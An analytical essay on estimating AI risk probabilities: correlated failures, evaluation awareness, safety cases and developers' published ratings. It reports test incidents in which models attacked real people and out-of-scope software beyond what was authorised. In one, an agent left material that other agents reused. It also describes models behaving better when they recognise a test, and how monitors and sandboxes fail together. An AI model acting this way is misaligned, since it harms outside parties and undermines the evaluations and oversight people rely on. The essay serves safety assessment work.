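Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and a task takes 10,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

Correlation can make this figure lower or higher. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains something that raises the chance of a harmful action to 1 per cent per step, and all other tasks are safe. The average per step is still one in 100,000, but only 0.1 per cent of tasks include a harmful action, and each of those tasks includes about 100 harmful actions.

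Suppose that an agent starts every task with a one in 100,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, but that one step in 10,000 brings a setback, which raises the chance to one in 1,000 per step for the rest of the task. The chance of at least one harmful action in a 10,000-step task is then about 63 per cent. A tester who used 100-step tasks would rarely see a setback. She would measure an average rate of about 1.5 harmful actions per 100,000 steps and, if she assumed that the steps were independent, forecast a 14 per cent chance for the 10,000-step task.

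There is some evidence that a model's behaviour changes during a task. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted a real person during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They found that the further the model had got with the task, the more often it claimed that the person was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

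The researchers also edited the model's notes to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked directly, the model then usually said that continuing would cause real harm. But when it resumed the task with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. Its answers to direct questions were therefore a poor guide to what it would do many steps into a difficult task.

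### Many copies, one cause

Copies of a network have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies, each with a one in a million chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one copy fails that day and about a one in 20,000 chance that two or more do. If the only cause of failure is a faulty instruction that goes to every copy, there is a one in a million chance that all 10,000 fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but a safeguard that can cope with one failed copy may be useless when all 10,000 fail at once.

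Copies can also influence one another. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in the July test left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. A failure in one run thus made failures in later runs more likely.

### Ten runs in 122

AISI ran that challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs (8.2 per cent), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against people or organisations outside the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent, but some agents built on what others had left behind, so the real uncertainty is greater.

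The rate varied between models, and none matched the overall rate. The behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent) and none of the other five models' 44 runs combined.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

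The 8.2 per cent figure is a reasonable forecast for the same mix of models on the same challenge under the same conditions, but it doesn't predict how often a model will behave this way for an ordinary customer. The R-fold bound can't extend the forecast to ordinary use, because nearly all ordinary requests had zero probability of appearing in the test. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere and has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incident does show that the probability wasn't negligible under conditions that evaluators had commonly used.

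### A rate of 29.2 per cent in simulation

AISI then built a simulated test of the same kind of behaviour, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 100 invented security challenges five times each and counted how often a model reached the most severe stage of an attack on software outside the permitted targets. The rates were 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

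These rates, too, apply to runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. The program that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, and most runs began with notes about a long series of failed attempts. Some runs ended before the model had finished trying, so longer ones might have given higher rates. The figures are therefore lower limits for these scenarios, but the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

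In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour, Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, Astra reached it in 4 of 49 runs.

Even the ranking of the two models may not carry over to other settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The two tests used different situations and criteria, so both results may be correct. To find out which model was safer for its customers, a developer would need a test based on what those customers do.

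### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a pre-release estimate of how likely it is to misbehave will be too low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

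Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of test inputs as tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on the rest at the same rate, p, as it would after release. The measured rate is then (1 − r)p. The true rate is about 1.8 times the measured rate if r is 45 per cent, and 100 times if r is 99 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero and no correction can recover p.

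Measuring r is difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in the models' written reasoning, and also asked the models afterwards what the test was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but identified one in 45 per cent of its answers to the later question. The first figure misses any awareness that the model didn't write down, and the second may include suspicion that the question prompted.

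A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. This could make it behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt, and the estimate would be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the simulated test on eight models and recorded how often each said its tools were returning fabricated results.

| Model | Reached the final stage | Main reason given when it didn't | Called tool results fabricated |
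|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
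| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The figure fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but the researchers can't confidently attribute this to better alignment. The later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and models that suspected one generally didn't attack. GPT-5.5's zero is also doubtful. That model mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might go further with better tools.

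### Which methods evaluation awareness affects

Even with access to the weights, an estimate may not hold after release if the method runs the network on test inputs, as importance sampling, activation extrapolation and probes all do. If the network recognises these inputs as a test, its activations and any estimate based on them will reflect how it behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves after release.

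White-box access lets researchers try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who changed a model's activations and made it behave more as it does in ordinary use. Changing activations may introduce new errors, as shifting them towards honesty did in *AuditBench*.

Calculation from the weights and formal proof avoid the problem in a different way, because they don't depend on how the network responds to a sample of test inputs. A sound bound over a region covers every input in it, whether or not the network processes it as a test. The input distribution still matters. If an analyst calculates a probability over inputs that look artificial, the result can be exactly right for those inputs and far too low for real ones. Neither approach yet works on a full-size language model, so all current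 estimates for such models come from methods that evaluation awareness can distort.

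## How can separate findings be combined into one probability?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have a list of defects from a code review, an estimate of how often the model fails per use, and an audit that changed how likely they think it is that the model has hidden behaviour. They may also have someone's judgement about how customers will use the model, which may be little more than a guess. Multiplying or averaging these findings directly would make no sense, so the developer has to choose one event, such as serious harm in the first year of use, and work out what each finding implies about its probability.

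### Safety cases and event trees

Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants often write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems pose no unacceptable risk.

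A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) analyse the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim depends on two others: that the model wouldn't make attackers more effective at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

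In probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst lists the events that could start an accident and traces what happens if each safeguard works or fails. She multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for paths that end in the same harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook for applying such techniques to AI. The workbook produces a report card with absolute estimates of risk, so that people can compare results from different kinds of assessment.

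Suppose the event is at least one seriously harmful action in a million agent tasks. With invented figures, the calculation might go as follows:

- A rare-event method puts the chance of a harmful action at one in a billion per task. The developer judges that real customers' inputs could make it ten times higher, which gives a 1 per cent chance over a million tasks.
- After a clean audit, the developer's credence in a hidden behaviour is 2.4 per cent, as in one of the earlier examples. If the behaviour exists, there is a 20 per cent chance that some task sets it off, which adds 0.48 per cent.
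- The code review found no way round the monitor, and in tests the monitor stopped 90 per cent of harmful actions. This reduces the two figures to 0.1 and 0.048 per cent.

The total is about 0.15 per cent.

### Safeguards that fail together

This total is correct only if the monitor works equally well on both paths. But a hidden behaviour that survived an audit is probably hard to recognise, and the monitor may miss it for the same reasons the audit did. If the monitor stops only 10 per cent of these actions, the probability of the second path rises to 0.43 per cent and the total to 0.53 per cent. The calculation should use the monitor's miss rate on behaviour that the audit has already missed, which may be much higher than its average miss rate in tests.

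Wrongly assuming independence can cause a far larger error when multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, as in ARC's example of three one-in-a-million conditions, than when combining claims that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven such claims, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. They calculated this in two ways. Raising 0.993 to the seventh power gives 95.2 per cent, assuming independence. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7 per cent gives a total doubt of 4.9 per cent. However the claims are related, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed this sum or be less than the largest single doubt, so dependence can change the total doubt by at most a factor of seven. A decision-maker can therefore add doubts about claims without studying how they are connected,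 but needs evidence that safeguards fail independently before multiplying their failure rates.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system that depends on safeguards of this kind. OpenAI uses several layers, including sandboxes (closed environments for running models) and monitoring, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Testers could run the monitor on the successful attempts to find out how often it catches what the sandbox misses. If it caught all of 300 independent attempts, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 1 per cent on its miss rate for attempts of that kind. A good sandbox would rarely let that many through, so the testers might have to weaken it, and the attempts that then succeeded might be easier to catch than real ones.

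Expert opinions can overlap too. Barrett and colleagues propose obtaining probabilities by a version of the Delphi method in which language models play all the experts, who give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent. But agreement between simulated experts that run on the same model is weak evidence, as is agreement between AI code reviewers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about Anthropic's assessments, in which the models acting as judges are very similar.

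### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a calculation that handles dependence properly may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion really gives its probability if the report's argument is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

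Suppose the argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. The total is about 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The table uses the same two assumptions about flaws and varies the estimate.

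| Estimate if the argument is sound | Total probability | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | more than 99.99% |

Lowering the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² barely changes the total here, but checking the argument well enough to halve the chance of a flaw would halve the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a flaw in the reasoning is certainly much larger.

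A flaw rate of 0.1 per cent is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a flaw. One safety analysis for an earlier collider took about 30 steps, and with a one in 10,000 chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 per cent. That collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed that its safety argument ignored a selection effect. Even if such disasters were common, observers would be found only on planets that had escaped them. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was still below 10⁻¹² a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs P(X|not A) as well as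 the chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation, and all three could affect estimates for neural networks. The presumption of independence might be an error of theory, and a fitted distribution with the wrong tail would be an error of model. The bug in the published code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition was an error of calculation. A formal proof reduces the chance of some errors, but the verifier may have a bug or the input distribution may be wrong.

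P(X|not A) is the hardest term to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what its value is. Evidence that doesn't depend on the argument can help. If 10,000 ordinary runs produced no failures, for example, the chance of failure on the next similar input is probably no more than about one in 10,000, even if a theoretical estimate of 10⁻⁹ is worthless. There may be no such evidence for catastrophes after release. If the analysis in the invented example had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance of serious harm in that case were 10 per cent, the total probability would rise from 0.53 to 1.0 per cent.

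The formula also shows that 95 per cent confidence in a safety case may be too low to support a very small probability. If the case puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance when the case is wrong, the 5 per cent doubt adds one in 2,000 to the overall probability. Reducing that contribution to one in 100 million would require a total doubt of one in a million, or about one in 7 million for each component of a seven-component case. Barrett and colleagues thought that even 99.3 per cent confidence in each component would be very hard to achieve.

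Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw can in general mean that the risk is lower than the estimate, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Since no argument is certain to be sound, they suggest adding independent arguments. The collider's defenders did this for black holes. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge in the way they would need to in order to be dangerous, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed old stars that we can still see.

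If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a one in a million chance that both are. But a proof and a rare-event estimate for a neural network may both rely on the same input distribution. If there is a one in 2,000 chance that this distribution is badly wrong, the chance that both arguments fail is at least one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher than if they were independent.

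### What developers publish

Anthropic mostly rates the risk of misalignment in words, and it has used "very low" for at least two levels of risk. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as very low risk. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's fuller description of the risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

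In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". As with Apollo's verdicts, a reader can't tell from the words how large the change from "very low" to "low" was. Anthropic is more specific about some capabilities, reporting, for example, that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development.

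The ratings rest on an argument much like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four weaker findings, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The findings come from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and an alignment assessment.

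The combined strength of four such findings depends on how much they overlap. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50 per cent, which an "unlikely" finding alone would lower to 20 per cent and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 33 per cent. If there are two findings of each kind and all four are independent, the combined probability is about 1.5 per cent. If three of them only repeat the evidence from one "unlikely" finding, it is 20 per cent. Some overlap seems likely, because a form of misalignment that today's tests can't detect could also have gone unnoticed in earlier models. Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is part of what Ord and colleagues mean by the argument being sound.

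OpenAI has concentrated on procedure. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines ask developers to:

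- penalise models that exploit their tests, and keep automated graders from seeing the models' reasoning;
- track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further training;
- attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store records so that agents can't alter them;
- run live monitors that catch most misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These are sensible rules for deciding who may stop a run and when, but they don't set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, also states its standard for release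 in words, requiring a developer to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and described its test as whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access.

### Numbers or words

The main argument for stating risks as numbers is that people can check them. If a developer forecasts two serious sandbox escapes in a year and there are eight, the forecast was almost certainly wrong, because at an average rate of two a year, eight or more would happen in only about one year in 900. A forecast of "low" risk is consistent with almost any result. Numbers also make it possible to compare models and to weigh a probability against the size of the harm.

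Critics reply that a figure for catastrophic risk has no track record and may look far more precise than it is. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to express their confidence as a number, and they leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that the most serious harms require. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method on smaller and more frequent disasters, as in the forecast of sandbox escapes. This helps, but a method that predicts escapes well may still be wrong about catastrophes with a different cause.

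*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when decision-makers can't avoid a choice, they have no alternative to rough probabilities from experts. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on. Someone who approves a release because the risk is "low" is also judging a probability, but too vaguely for others to see where they disagree.

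Both forms are open to bias. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that asking people to argue for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. They could choose probabilities to suit that answer as easily as they could choose words. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to find flaws in the case. They think assessing confidence is worthwhile even when the number isn't credible, because the work exposes doubts that developers can investigate.

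Developers can avoid false precision more easily if they publish ranges and keep the parts of the estimate separate. In the earlier example, the argument gave 10⁻⁹. If the chance of a flaw is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe given a flaw is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the total is between about one in a million and one in 200. The range is very wide, but a decision-maker can see from it that the argument's figure hardly matters and that the next step should be to look for flaws.
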